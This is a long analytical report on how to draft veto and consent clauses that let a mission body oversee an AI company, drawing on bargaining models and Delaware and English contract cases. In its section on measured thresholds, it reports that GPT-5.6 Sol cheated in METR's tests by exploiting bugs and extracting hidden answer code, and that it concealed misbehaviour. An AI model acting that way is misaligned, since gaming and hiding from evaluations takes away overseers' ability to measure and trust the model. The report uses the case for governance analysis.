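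If the company is unsure what the body would refuse, it may have to offer more. Suppose again that the fallback is 10, but the managers think the body's ideal could be either 8 or 9. A body with an ideal of 8 would accept 6, but one with an ideal of 9 would accept nothing below 8. The managers can offer 6 and risk ending up with 10, or offer 8, which either kind of body would accept. If they care only about the average distance from their own ideal of 2, they will offer 8 whenever they think 9 is the likelier ideal. If the body's ideal is in fact 8, it then gets what it wants.

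In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020) study a proposer who is unsure of the veto holder's preferences and can offer a menu of options. Under conditions they consider reasonable, the proposer does best by letting the holder choose anything between the fallback and the proposer's own ideal, which largely cancels the advantage of making the proposal. The proposer offers less choice when it believes the holder's preferences are probably close to its own, because it worries less about a refusal. A mission body whose trustees are known to be friendly to management may therefore receive worse offers than one whose views are hard to predict. A veto clause has to state which decisions need consent, but the body has no reason to publish the least it would accept.

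The body may be the side that lacks information. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) models a proposer who picks one plan from several that only he can see, and a responder who may be unable to judge it. One example has eight plans, and the responder has a one-in-four chance of being able to evaluate the plan she receives. A plan drawn at random would benefit both sides about 86% of the time. But the proposer chooses the plan, so she has to consider why he chose it.

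The proposer offers a plan that is good for both sides in about 84% of cases. A responder who cannot evaluate the plan nevertheless accepts it only about 17% of the time, and even including the cases where she can evaluate it, only 34% of proposals pass. Her caution is rational, because if she accepted everything, he would exploit her trust much more often. If he could bind himself to propose only plans that help them both, his expected payoff would rise from 0.58 to 1.47 and hers from 0.1 to 0.53.

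This gives a company a selfish reason to want a mission body that understands its models. Trustees who cannot understand a safety evaluation may refuse a release they would have welcomed if they had understood it. Ali and colleagues found that both sides can gain when the responder is more likely to be informed, mainly because more proposals pass. They suggest that the US Senate might have trusted the Treaty of Versailles more if President Woodrow Wilson had involved senators in designing it. Similarly, a company that will need the mission body's consent to finish a project has good reason to consult it early.

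More information helps the mission body less if the company chooses what the body sees. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) models a proposer who designs the test whose result the veto holder will see. When the proposer expects serious enough disagreement, it does best to reveal only part of the truth, and a test with two possible results is enough to do this. A company that selected its own safety tests and reported only "pass" or "fail" could therefore win consent it might not otherwise get. This is much harder if the mission body can commission its own tests, or at least see the full results.

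### What a veto cannot do

A veto can only prevent action. If safeguards are now at level 2 and the body wants level 8, the company can keep them at 2 by proposing nothing, which leaves the body nothing to veto. The body cannot use a veto to make managers fund safety research, warn users about a fault, or withdraw a model that customers already have. For these, it needs either the power to give orders itself or directors who will give them.

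A body with a veto can sometimes bargain for actions it has no power to order, if the company needs its consent for something else. For example, trustees might agree to a release on condition that the company pays for another six months of testing. But this leverage lasts only as long as the managers want something that requires consent, and a company content with what happens if there is no agreement can wait indefinitely.

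The right to make the proposal has a value of its own. With a fallback of 10, the company proposes 6 and the body accepts. If the body made the proposal and the company could only accept or refuse, the body would propose 8, and the company would accept because 10 is worse for it. In this example, the body ends up two points worse off only because it can't make the proposal.

A body that will face many proposals can recover some of this by refusing offers it would accept if it were deciding only once. If it says in advance that it will refuse anything below 8, and the managers believe it, they will offer 8 rather than end up with 10. Ali and colleagues note that a responder able to commit would reject some mutually beneficial proposals to draw out better ones. The commitment is hard to keep. If the managers offer 7 anyway, refusing leaves the body with 10, two points from its ideal, while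 7 is only one point away, so the body has to care enough about the next negotiation to accept a worse result in this one.

Delay makes that resolve harder to keep. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022), the proposer can make a new offer after each refusal, and the gains from agreement shrink for both sides with every round. Delay might hurt a mission body as well as the company, particularly if the body accepts Anthropic's argument that commercial success pays for safety research. When competitors release new models every few weeks, the company could lose customers to a rival's less careful model during a month of negotiation.

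Suppose the body would eventually get its ideal of 8 by holding out, but each week of negotiation is as bad for it as losing one point on the scale. If it expects to need three weeks, it will accept 5 today. If it expects to need six, it will accept 2, the same result as under consultation, even though nobody has overridden its veto.

Delay that hurts only the company has the opposite effect if the managers are unsure what the body would accept. In the example where the body's ideal was either 8 or 9, the managers made the safe offer of 8 only if they thought the ideal was more likely to be 9. If a refusal also cost them sales worth four points, they would offer 8 unless they were at least 75% sure that the body would accept 6.

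## Writing a trigger that a court can check

In these bargaining examples, both sides knew when the company needed consent. But managers who expect a refusal can also argue that they never had to ask. A veto applies only once its trigger has occurred, and if the two sides disagree about whether it has, a judge must decide. How hard this is to decide depends on which of four kinds of trigger the drafters chose.

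| Trigger | Example | What a judge has to decide | How managers might avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed act | Selling the company, amending its charter | Has the company done this, or is it about to? | Get the same result through an act that is not on the list |
| Measured threshold | A set amount of training compute, a set score on a test | What is the figure, measured in the agreed way? | Stay just under the figure, or influence the measurement |
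| Judgement | A "material safety risk" | What do the words mean, and do the facts fit them? | Argue that the risk is tolerable |
| Outside finding | A named panel concludes that a model is dangerous | Did the right people answer the right question? | Never put the question to the panel, or starve it of information |

### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a precise legal test a rule and a broad one a standard. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow gave the example of a rule against driving faster than 55 miles an hour and a standard against driving at an excessive speed. Lawmakers who write the rule decide in advance how fast is too fast, while the standard leaves that decision to a judge afterwards. Rules take more work to write but less to apply, so Kaplow argued that they are worth the trouble when similar situations keep coming up. When situations are rare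 and varied, a standard avoids the work of answering questions that may never arise.

A mission body deals with both frequent and rare situations. AI companies release models so often that a precise definition of "release" would soon be worth the effort of drafting it. Seriously dangerous models have been much rarer, and the next one may be dangerous in a way that nobody thought to list.

Robert Scott and George Triantis argue in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (2006) that the parties to a contract can pay lawyers to write precise terms at the start, or agree on vague terms and pay for a lawsuit if they fall out. Vague terms can be a sensible choice because a judge who rules after the event knows things that the drafters could not. But that knowledge helps only if one side can prove the relevant facts at an affordable cost.

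Broad standards work badly for a mission body because the company holds most of the evidence about its own models, and a ruling after a release may come too late to help. But managers can plan around precise rules, because they know exactly what those rules cover.

### Listed acts and the U.S. Steel golden share

A golden share is a share, usually held by a government, that gives its holder a veto or other control over certain company decisions. Britain has one in the defense company BAE Systems, but they are rare in the United States, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). In June 2025 President Donald Trump nevertheless made one a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel.

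The share lets the president appoint one director and requires the company to obtain consent for certain actions. Holland & Knight's summary includes "reductions in committed capital" among them. AIST's *Trump Appoints Two Commerce Officials to Oversee U. S. Steel Golden Share* (2025) also lists changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh, relocating the company abroad and closing production facilities. While Trump is president, the charter requires "written consent" from him or a person he designates. At other times, S&P Global reported, consent must come from the agencies that monitor the deal, represented by the Treasury and Commerce departments.

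A judge could easily settle some of these items, such as whether the headquarters is still in Pittsburgh. To decide whether the company has reduced its committed capital, a judge would need the figure in the national security agreement between the companies and the government, which Weil, another law firm, noted was not public. A plant closure is even harder to judge, because a steelmaker can run a plant down in stages. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the terms in June 2025, he described an exception for "normal course temporary idling", so a judge would also have to decide what counts as normal and temporary.

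This problem arose within three months at the plant in Granite City, Illinois. The plant had idled its last working blast furnace in 2023 and was processing steel slabs. In early September 2025 U.S. Steel told its nearly 800 workers there that slab processing would stop by November. The company planned to keep paying them, which Lutnick called "nonsense", according to Fortune (2025). Whatever the reason for that plan, it would have let U.S. Steel argue that it was not closing anything.

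Lutnick learned of the plan and called the chief executive, Dave Burritt. On 19 September, U.S. Steel announced that the plant would keep processing slabs "indefinitely" but did not say whether government pressure was the reason, SupplyChainBrain reported.

Accounts differ on whether Trump used the golden share. *Trump officials blocked US Steel from stopping work at plant*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Lutnick told Burritt that Trump "was invoking" it. *White House confirms use of 'golden share' to intervene at Granite City* (Bernard, 2025) quoted the White House as saying it had blocked the idling "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". The White House's version is more careful and describes a threat to use the share. None of these accounts mentions a request for consent or a written refusal.

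Strictly, a consent right applies without anyone invoking it. U.S. Steel had to obtain written consent before stopping work at Granite City if that action was on the list, and otherwise the president had no right to invoke. Lutnick's call let both sides avoid settling whether it was on the list. Trump also seems to have named William Kimmitt, the official who would exercise the consent rights for him, only in a letter that the Federal Register (2025) published in November, two months after the dispute.

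The episode shows that a listed act can work without a lawsuit, but the holder was the president of the United States, who has many other ways to put pressure on a steel company. A mission body making the same call to a chief executive would have to rely much more on the trigger's wording.

### How Delaware courts read a list

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Delaware judges treat a special right attached to one class of stock as an exception to the normal way a company makes decisions, so whoever claims the right must find it clearly expressed in the charter. If the charter lists the acts that the right covers, judges do not add acts that the drafters left out. Three disputes over preferred stock, which typically ranks ahead of common stock for dividends and repayment, depended on whether the charter mentioned mergers.

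*Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1989) arose from the merger of Time and Warner. A Chris-Craft subsidiary held Warner preferred stock, and Warner's charter gave the preferred holders a vote on changes that harmed their rights. The merger would replace their shares with new preferred stock in Time, and Chris-Craft argued that this harmed their rights. Chancellor William Allen ruled that the preferred holders had no separate vote, because any harm to them would come from the merger and not from an amendment to Warner's charter. Delaware's corporate statute covers mergers and amendments in different sections, and the charter's voting clause followed the language of the section on amendments.

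In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the company proposed to merge into a subsidiary. The merger would eliminate the old charter, along with the preferred stockholders' special rights, and give those stockholders common stock. The charter gave one series of preferred stock a vote on harmful changes to the charter "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The Delaware Supreme Court held that these words gave the holders a vote on the merger. It added that a clause mentioning only amendment, alteration or repeal would not have done so, and said that future drafters now had clear guidance.

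In *Benchmark Capital Partners v. Vague* (2002), the venture capital firm Benchmark held preferred stock in Juniper Financial, a credit card company that needed money. The stock carried a veto over material adverse changes to its rights and over the issue of stock ranking ahead of it. Juniper's larger backer, a Canadian bank, was willing to invest more in return for new senior stock. Juniper created a subsidiary, merged it into itself and used the merger to rewrite its charter. Benchmark asked for an injunction and lost, because its veto did not expressly cover changes made through a merger. Juniper's business was the same after the merger, but Benchmark's investment now ranked behind the bank's new stock.

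Managers could use the same method against a mission body. Suppose an AI company needs the body's consent to "amend the statement of its mission". The managers set up an empty company whose charter has a weaker mission, then merge the AI company into it. Nobody has amended the old mission, but it no longer binds anyone. The investors in these cases were fighting over money, but a judge might look harder for a way to protect a public purpose. Counting on that would be unwise, because a mission body that holds a special class of stock is asking the court for the same sort of exception as Benchmark did.

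Drafters usually solve this by listing the ways a change could be made as well as the change itself. A clause can require consent for any change to the mission, whether by amendment, merger, consolidation, conversion into another kind of entity or otherwise, and whether the company acts itself or through a subsidiary. Restrictions on selling the company need a similar list, because an AI company could permanently license its models to someone else without any shares changing hands. That might leave the mission body with little of importance to oversee.

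### Measured thresholds

A number ought to be easier for a judge to check than a description. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is probably the easiest number in AI to check, because data centers keep records of what their chips do. Lawmakers already use it in California's SB 53, passed in 2025, which applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Even a compute threshold needs a rule for what to count. Suppose a veto applies above 10²⁶ operations, and the company uses 0.9 × 10²⁶ for a model's initial training and another 0.3 × 10²⁶ for later training that teaches it to carry out long tasks. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ is over the threshold, but the initial training alone is under it. California's law counts both stages. A private clause that refers only to "training compute" lets managers argue for the smaller figure. However carefully drafters define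 it, compute is also only a proxy for how dangerous a model is. A company that learns to train more efficiently can build a more dangerous model without crossing the threshold.

A test score is closer to the real concern but much easier to dispute. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

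The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts. The last column below applies each estimate to an imaginary clause that requires the mission body's consent for models with a horizon of 16 hours or more.

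| How METR treats cheating | Estimated horizon | Consent needed at 16 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | No |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | Yes |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Yes |

The uncertainty around each estimate is also very large. METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 40 hours under the standard method, and from 13 to 11,400 hours if it discards the attempts that involved cheating. Both intervals include 16 hours. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. In a lawsuit, both sides would quote METR accurately, with the company citing the first row and the mission body citing the other two.

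The standard method counts cheating as failure, so a model that cheats more gets a lower score. If a veto clause used this method, then among equally capable models, the one that cheats most would be the least likely to trigger the veto.

A clause based on a test therefore has to specify more than the threshold number. It has to identify the version of the test, which for GPT-5.6 Sol was Time Horizon 1.1, and the software and instructions used with it, since METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. It also has to identify the version of the model. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one, and a company that could choose between them after seeing the scores would have a reason to pick whichever gave the result it wanted.

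Who runs the test matters at least as much. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for handling severe risks, describes setting "thresholds we can measure", but Not For Private Gain points out that an internal group is responsible for determining whether a model has crossed one. In November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared capability thresholds for the whole industry, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures because OpenAI calculates them with internal code. It also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and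 miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. If a veto depended on perplexity, a judge would have no independent way to check the figure, however exact it was.

The scoring rule has to cover both cheating and uncertainty. A model with a central estimate of 11.3 hours is below a 16-hour threshold, but the top of its confidence interval may be well above it, so the clause needs to specify which figure counts. It also needs to specify a test date, because a score applies only to the version tested, and further training or better tools can make it obsolete before release.

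Finally, the parties need to agree on what happens when the test becomes obsolete, which in AI may take only a year or two. Lenders had this problem with LIBOR, an interest rate that a huge number of loans and other contracts referred to. When LIBOR was about to end, many older contracts had no workable replacement for it, and in 2022 the US Congress passed a law to supply one. Congress is unlikely to do the same for a mission body whose benchmark has stopped working.

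A clause that dealt with all this might read:

> The Company may not give anyone outside the Company access to a model without the Trust's prior written consent, unless METR has certified within the past 60 days that the final version of the model scores below 16 hours on Time Horizon 1.1. METR shall calculate the score three ways, with cheating counted as failure, counted as success, and left out, and the highest result applies. The Company also needs consent if METR cannot give a reliable score, or if METR no longer offers the test and the parties have not agreed on a successor.

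Under this wording, the company needs consent unless it has a clean certificate, so the veto stays in place when a measurement fails. GPT-5.6 Sol would have needed consent because its measurement failed. This default is important because, if the drafters had required consent only after METR certified a score of 16 hours or more, the same failed measurement would have let the company go ahead.

### Leaving it to judgement

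Drafters who distrust numerical thresholds can give the mission body a veto over releases that pose a "material safety risk". This wording covers unforeseen dangers, but it leaves a judge to decide which harms count, how likely they must be, and whether to compare the new model with the old one, with a competitor's or with no release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has rights over actions relating to "safety and security", a phrase the company has not publicly defined.

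Judges do apply vague words of this kind. Merger agreements commonly let the buyer withdraw if the target suffers a "material adverse effect", and lawyers generally regard *Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018) as the first case where a Delaware court let a buyer withdraw on that ground. Akorn, a drug maker, had serious problems with the reliability of its laboratory data. The judge estimated that these would cost about $900 million, or 21% of the company's value, and decided that this was material. He needed a trial and a 246-page opinion to reach that decision, even though he could express the harm in dollars. A court would have no market price to use for the risk that a model will help somebody attack a hospital's computers.

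Experts may disagree about which way the evidence points. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehavior. METR took some reassurance from this because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. It added that it could worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A judge with no technical training would struggle to decide which test result shows a material risk.

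Drafters can make the judge's task easier by making the veto depend on the trustees' judgement. If it applies whenever "the trustees determine in good faith" that a release poses a material safety risk, the trustees must show only that they honestly reached that view, and the judge doesn't have to assess the model. The Ben & Jerry's agreement fell between a good-faith test and an objective one. Its directors could block actions that they "reasonably" found inconsistent with the brand's integrity, and a court can examine whether a finding was reasonable. Investors will probably resist a good-faith test because it comes close to a veto over everything, though they might accept it for model releases alone.

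OpenAI's best-known safety promise depends on judgement at almost every point. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI said it would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, and that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

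The last phrase is a forecast rather than a measurable threshold, and OpenAI did not say who would make it. A judge would also have to decide whether a rival was value-aligned and whether it was ahead. The managers of the company that is losing the race would have to admit all this first. Even if they did, a judge could order them to do very little, because OpenAI left the details to be negotiated later.

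It isn't clear whether OpenAI still stands by the promise. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out a new list of principles in April 2026 that does not include it. He wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That goes further than Altman, who did not say that his list replaced the Charter. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. Not For Private Gain adds that OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general require OpenAI Group to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. It has asked the company to confirm that the promise still holds and to explain how it would work.

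### Asking an outsider

A trigger clause can name an outsider to decide the technical question instead of the judge. Delaware courts are familiar with this arrangement from disputes over company sales, where an accounting firm often settles the final price. They distinguish an arbitrator, who can decide a whole dispute, from an expert, who answers a specific factual question. In *Penton v. Informa* (2018), the judge treated an accounting firm as an expert and kept the interpretation of the contract for the court. A mission body should therefore ask its outsider a factual question, such as whether a model gained access to a computer system without permission. If the question is whether the model is "safe enough under this agreement", the parties may end up back in court over what the agreement means.

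AI companies have started to give suitable outsiders access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its first assessors, with protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. A veto clause could name one of these groups, but it would have to guarantee that the finding reaches the mission body. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR said it had not changed its conclusions in response to OpenAI's review, but acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

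The most prominent outside finding in an AI contract concerned money. The commercial rights of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor, were to change when OpenAI achieved AGI, so the two companies had to decide when that would be. In 2019 OpenAI said that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", and it later said that its nonprofit board would determine when it had reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts that a 2023 agreement between the companies reportedly replaced the board's determination with a financial test. Under that test, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The test was still inexact, because someone had to judge whether a system could generate profits it had not yet earned.

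In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified that AGI had been reached. Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's announcement did not say who would sit on the panel, what evidence they would see or how long they would have.

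A neutral panel made sense for OpenAI and Microsoft because OpenAI would have gained from a finding of AGI, which would have ended its payments, and Microsoft would have gained from delay. The panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, but that was safe enough when OpenAI had a financial reason to declare it. Under a safety veto, a company that wants to release a model has an incentive not to ask an expert whether it is dangerous. The mission body must therefore be able to ask the expert directly, and the company must be required to wait for the answer.

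The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 the two companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for establishing it had not changed. On 27 April they announced an amendment under which OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI 2026). Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison inferred that the AGI clause was dead, and noted that The Verge had reached the same view. The inference is a good one, but OpenAI's announcement did not mention the panel or Microsoft's rights to research methods, so the panel may still formally apply to those rights. The revenue payments no longer depend on the panel, and there is no public sign that it ever had to decide anything.

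Two large companies with good lawyers thus gave up on defining AGI for their payments and used a date instead. A mission body cannot use a date, because nobody knows when a dangerous model will arrive. It can get much of the same certainty by making release the listed act, so that the company needs consent to release any new model, safe or not. A judge then only has to decide whether the company released a new model, while the trustees and managers argue about whether it is dangerous. The drawback is that the trustees must deal with every release, including dozens of harmless ones. Exempting minor updates would reduce that work, but it would also give managers a reason to describe the next model as a minor update.

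## Notice, deadlines and proof that the company complied

A veto needs a procedure because trustees can't decide anything until the company sends them a request, even when every new release needs their consent. The company determines that it needs consent, sends the mission body a notice with the relevant documents, and waits for the body to vote. The clause sets out what happens if the body consents, refuses or doesn't respond. A gap at any of these points lets reluctant managers avoid the veto and can leave honest ones unsure whether they may act.

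### From the trigger to the answer

The company is usually the first to learn that a trigger has occurred, because it runs most of the tests. If a clause applies only once the company "becomes aware" of a danger, managers have a reason to test late or not at all. A court may also have to decide whether one engineer's suspicion counts as the company's awareness. Drafters can avoid these problems by specifying when the test must take place, such as at the end of training, and naming the officer who must report the result.

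If the company only has to "notify" the mission body, it can send a one-line email saying that it plans a launch. The trustees would then have to ask for everything else, as the Ben & Jerry's directors did, while the launch date approached. A list of required documents prevents this. For a model launch, the list would include the outside tester's full report, the company's own test results, including the bad ones, and a plan showing who will get the model and under what safeguards.

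The standstill needs a clear start. European merger law has a well-tested version, which *The Global Legal Post*'s *Merger Control Law Guide* (2026) calls "mandatory and suspensory". Companies planning a large merger must notify the European Commission and may not complete the merger until the Commission clears it or the law presumes clearance. The first deadline runs from the day the Commission receives the complete notification, according to a European Commission overview (2021). If any letter could start the mission body's fourteen days, managers could send an incomplete file and spend ten of those days answering questions about it. But trustees could abuse a completeness rule by repeatedly asking for more documents, so a clause might give them three working days to list what is missing.

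The clause must also specify what the company may not do during the standstill. In 2018 the European Commission fined the telecoms group Altice €124.5 million, partly because it had begun to influence a Portuguese company's business before the Commission approved the purchase. An AI company could do something similar by giving a model to "preview" customers before the trustees had finished their review.

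A stated voting rule matters most when a body is short of members. Suppose a trust has five seats, two of them vacant, and the chair emails the chief executive that a release "looks fine". Without a voting rule, the company can argue that the chair spoke for the trust, while the other trustees insist that they made no decision. If the clause requires the signatures of a majority of trustees in office, two of the three must sign, so the chair's email has no effect.

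When trustees consent to a release, they should specify the model version and release plan they are consenting to, and when the consent expires. Otherwise managers might use consent to a small trial to justify releasing the model to everyone. When trustees refuse, they should specify when the company may ask again. Without a limit, managers can submit the same release every week until the trustees tire of refusing it.

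### What silence means

Trustees may fail to answer by the deadline because they are ill, divided or still reading. If the clause treats silence as consent, their only protection is the standstill, the period in which the company must wait before acting, and managers gain by sending the documents just before a holiday. If it treats silence as refusal, the deadline mostly helps the company, which at least knows by a fixed date whether it has consent.

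European merger law presumes clearance when the Commission misses its deadline. That is reasonable for a regulator with a permanent professional staff, but a handful of part-time trustees are more likely to miss a deadline by accident, and the harm from a dangerous release may be irreversible. A mission body's silence should therefore normally count as refusal. Under this rule, however, a trust whose members had all resigned would block every release, so investors could fairly ask for a way out, such as a court's power to appoint a temporary trustee.

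If the clause requires the trustees' written consent but doesn't say how to treat silence, a company that gets no reply doesn't have consent. But managers can argue that the trustees' habit of not replying had come to count as consent, and a Delaware case shows that such an argument can succeed.

Spanish Broadcasting System, a radio and television company, issued preferred stock with a conditional veto. If dividends went unpaid for four consecutive quarters, the holders could elect two directors, and the company could not take on certain new debt without first paying what it owed or obtaining a waiver. From 2009 it paid one dividend a year. The holders later said their rights had been triggered because money had been overdue for four quarters in a row. The company said the trigger required four missed payments in a row, so one payment a year avoided it.

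Spanish Broadcasting System announced one new borrowing in May 2011, almost three months before the deal closed, and a second in January 2012, eleven days before closing. Two large investors, Lehman Brothers Holdings and T. Rowe Price, did not object to either. Lehman sued in February 2013, and T. Rowe Price followed. In *Lehman Brothers Holdings Inc. v. Spanish Broadcasting System, Inc.*, Vice Chancellor Glasscock (2014) ruled that even if the investors had held a right to stop the borrowing, they had lost their claim through acquiescence. He did not decide what the trigger for that right meant.

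As Glasscock defined acquiescence, the company had to show five things:

- The investors stayed silent.
- They knew their rights.
- They knew or expected that the company would probably rely on their silence.
- The company knew of the silence.
- The company relied on it to its own detriment.

The investors said they had not realised the trigger had occurred. But the stock's terms and the missed dividends were public, so the judge treated the investors as having known about it. Later in 2014, the Delaware Supreme Court found no error in this.

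Glasscock said the result might differ for a small investor whom nobody would expect to watch the company closely. A mission body could hardly make that argument, because its job is to watch the company. Its information rights might count against it, since a judge could assume that trustees knew whatever they were entitled to see. A clause saying that only a signed document can waive the veto would help, but might not be enough. The terms of the Spanish Broadcasting stock already barred anyone from waiving the consequences of unpaid dividends without the holder's consent. Trustees who learn of a breach should object in writing within days.

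### A company that acts without asking

In September 2019 AB Stable, owned by a Chinese insurance group, agreed to sell fifteen luxury American hotels to MAPS Hotels, part of the South Korean group Mirae, for $5.8 billion. Until the sale closed, AB Stable had to run the hotels in the ordinary course of business, consistent with past practice, unless MAPS gave prior written consent, which it could not unreasonably withhold. When the pandemic reached the United States in early 2020, AB Stable closed two hotels and sharply cut staff and services at the others without first getting MAPS's consent. MAPS then refused to complete the purchase.

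In *AB Stable v. MAPS Hotels* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court held that AB Stable breached its sale contract by changing how it ran its hotels during the pandemic without first asking MAPS, the buyer, for consent. AB Stable argued that it had responded as any sensible hotel owner would, but the contract required it to follow its own past practice, not to do what was reasonable in a pandemic. It could have complied by asking, and MAPS could not have refused without a good reason. Because of the breach, MAPS got out of the deal and recovered its deposit of about $580 million.

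By the same reasoning, managers who released a model without asking could not defend themselves by showing that the model was safe or that sensible trustees would have agreed. English law is similar on this point. According to *U.K. Commercial contracts* (2012), a guide by the law firm King & Spalding, a party that needs consent to transfer a contract must seek it and cannot assume that the other side would say yes.

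A request made in advance is more than a formality because it lets the holder ask questions and propose conditions while the company can still change its plan. But MAPS only needed permission to walk away. A mission body would usually want a court order stopping or reversing the release, which is harder to obtain.

### "Consent not to be unreasonably withheld"

Companies often accept a veto only if the holder agrees not to withhold consent unreasonably. The best-known English case on these words in a commercial contract arose from a sale in 2007, when 3M's British subsidiary bought Acolyte, which made a test for MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. 3M paid £10.4 million and promised a further sum based on sales in 2009. It also agreed not to close the business without the sellers' consent, which they could not unreasonably withhold.

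The test sold badly, and 3M asked the sellers to let it close the business in return for part of the further payment. They demanded the maximum. 3M closed the business anyway in December 2008 and argued that their refusal was unreasonable. Mr Justice Hamblen decided in the sellers' favor in *Porton Capital Technology Funds v 3M UK Holdings Ltd* (2011). William Fry's *When is it Reasonable to Withhold Consent in a Commercial Contract?* (2011) summarizes the principles he applied. The party asking for consent must show that the refusal is unreasonable. The refusing party does not have to show that it was right, and it does not have to weigh the other side's interests against its own unless the balance is completely disproportionate.

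These principles leave the holder with a fair amount of power, but the wording is a significant concession for trustees. A judge would make the final decision on the refusal, and managers could gamble on winning in court, as 3M did. An AI company could also try to prove that the refusal was disproportionate by comparing billions of dollars in lost sales with a danger that the trustees cannot quantify.

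The wording also reduces the trustees' bargaining power. King & Spalding note that a party may not use a refusal to obtain a collateral benefit or change the original contract's terms. Trustees could probably refuse a release until the company had tested the model for another six months, but they could not reasonably refuse it to win another seat on the board.

Litigation over reasonableness can be slow. Hamblen heard the dispute over 23 days, with five expert witnesses, and gave judgment almost three years after the business had closed. Much of the evidence concerned other questions, such as how well 3M had marketed the test. Even so, a similar dispute over a model would probably outlast the model's commercial life.

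Companies can reasonably worry that trustees will never decide. English landlords once exploited this kind of delay. A tenant who wanted to transfer a lease could ask a court to declare that the landlord was unreasonably withholding consent, but few prospective tenants would wait for the result. *Consent to Assign or Sublet*, by property barristers at Falcon Chambers, describes landlords as able to "hold tenants to ransom". Parliament responded with the *Landlord and Tenant Act 1988*, which requires a landlord to decide within a reasonable time and give written reasons for a refusal. If the tenant sues, the landlord has to show that it met these duties and that its refusal was reasonable.

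A fixed deadline deals with delay without giving a judge control over the decision itself. If investors also insist on a reasonableness test, the trustees can ask for a list of refusals that always count as reasonable, such as any refusal after an outside tester has recorded a score above an agreed level. They should also ask for the clause to define reasonableness in terms of the company's mission. English law lets the refusing party consider its own interests, but a trust with no financial stake has no obvious interests of its own, so a judge might consider the company's interests instead.

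### Who has to prove what

A mission body that sues for breach would normally have to prove the breach. The Court of Chancery explained the Delaware approach in its 2020 trial ruling on the hotels, *AB Stable VIII LLC v MAPS Hotels and Resorts One LLC*. The judge assumed that parties keep their contracts, so MAPS had to prove that AB Stable had departed from the ordinary course. AB Stable had to prove any exception it relied on. The court was also reluctant to make either side prove a negative, and it cited an insurance case in which the party with better access to the information had to prove that an exception applied.

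The wording of a veto clause can determine who has to prove whether consent was needed. If the company needs consent "if a model scores 50 or more", the trustees must prove the score, even though the company holds most of the evidence. If it needs consent "unless an outside tester has certified a score below 50", the certificate is an exception, and the company must produce it. The clause can also state that the company has to prove compliance.

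Whoever has the burden, a judge will want records made at the time.

| Record | What it helps to prove | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dated notice with proof of receipt | When the standstill began | The attached file may be incomplete |
| Outside tester's report | The score, and the versions of the test and model | The company may deploy a different version |
| Officer's certificate, signed by a named manager | That someone senior vouched for the file | The manager may not know about a missing result |
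| Deployment log | Who used which version, and when | The company writes it and could leave entries out |
| Independent inspection | Whether the other records match the company's systems | The inspector sees only what the agreement allows |

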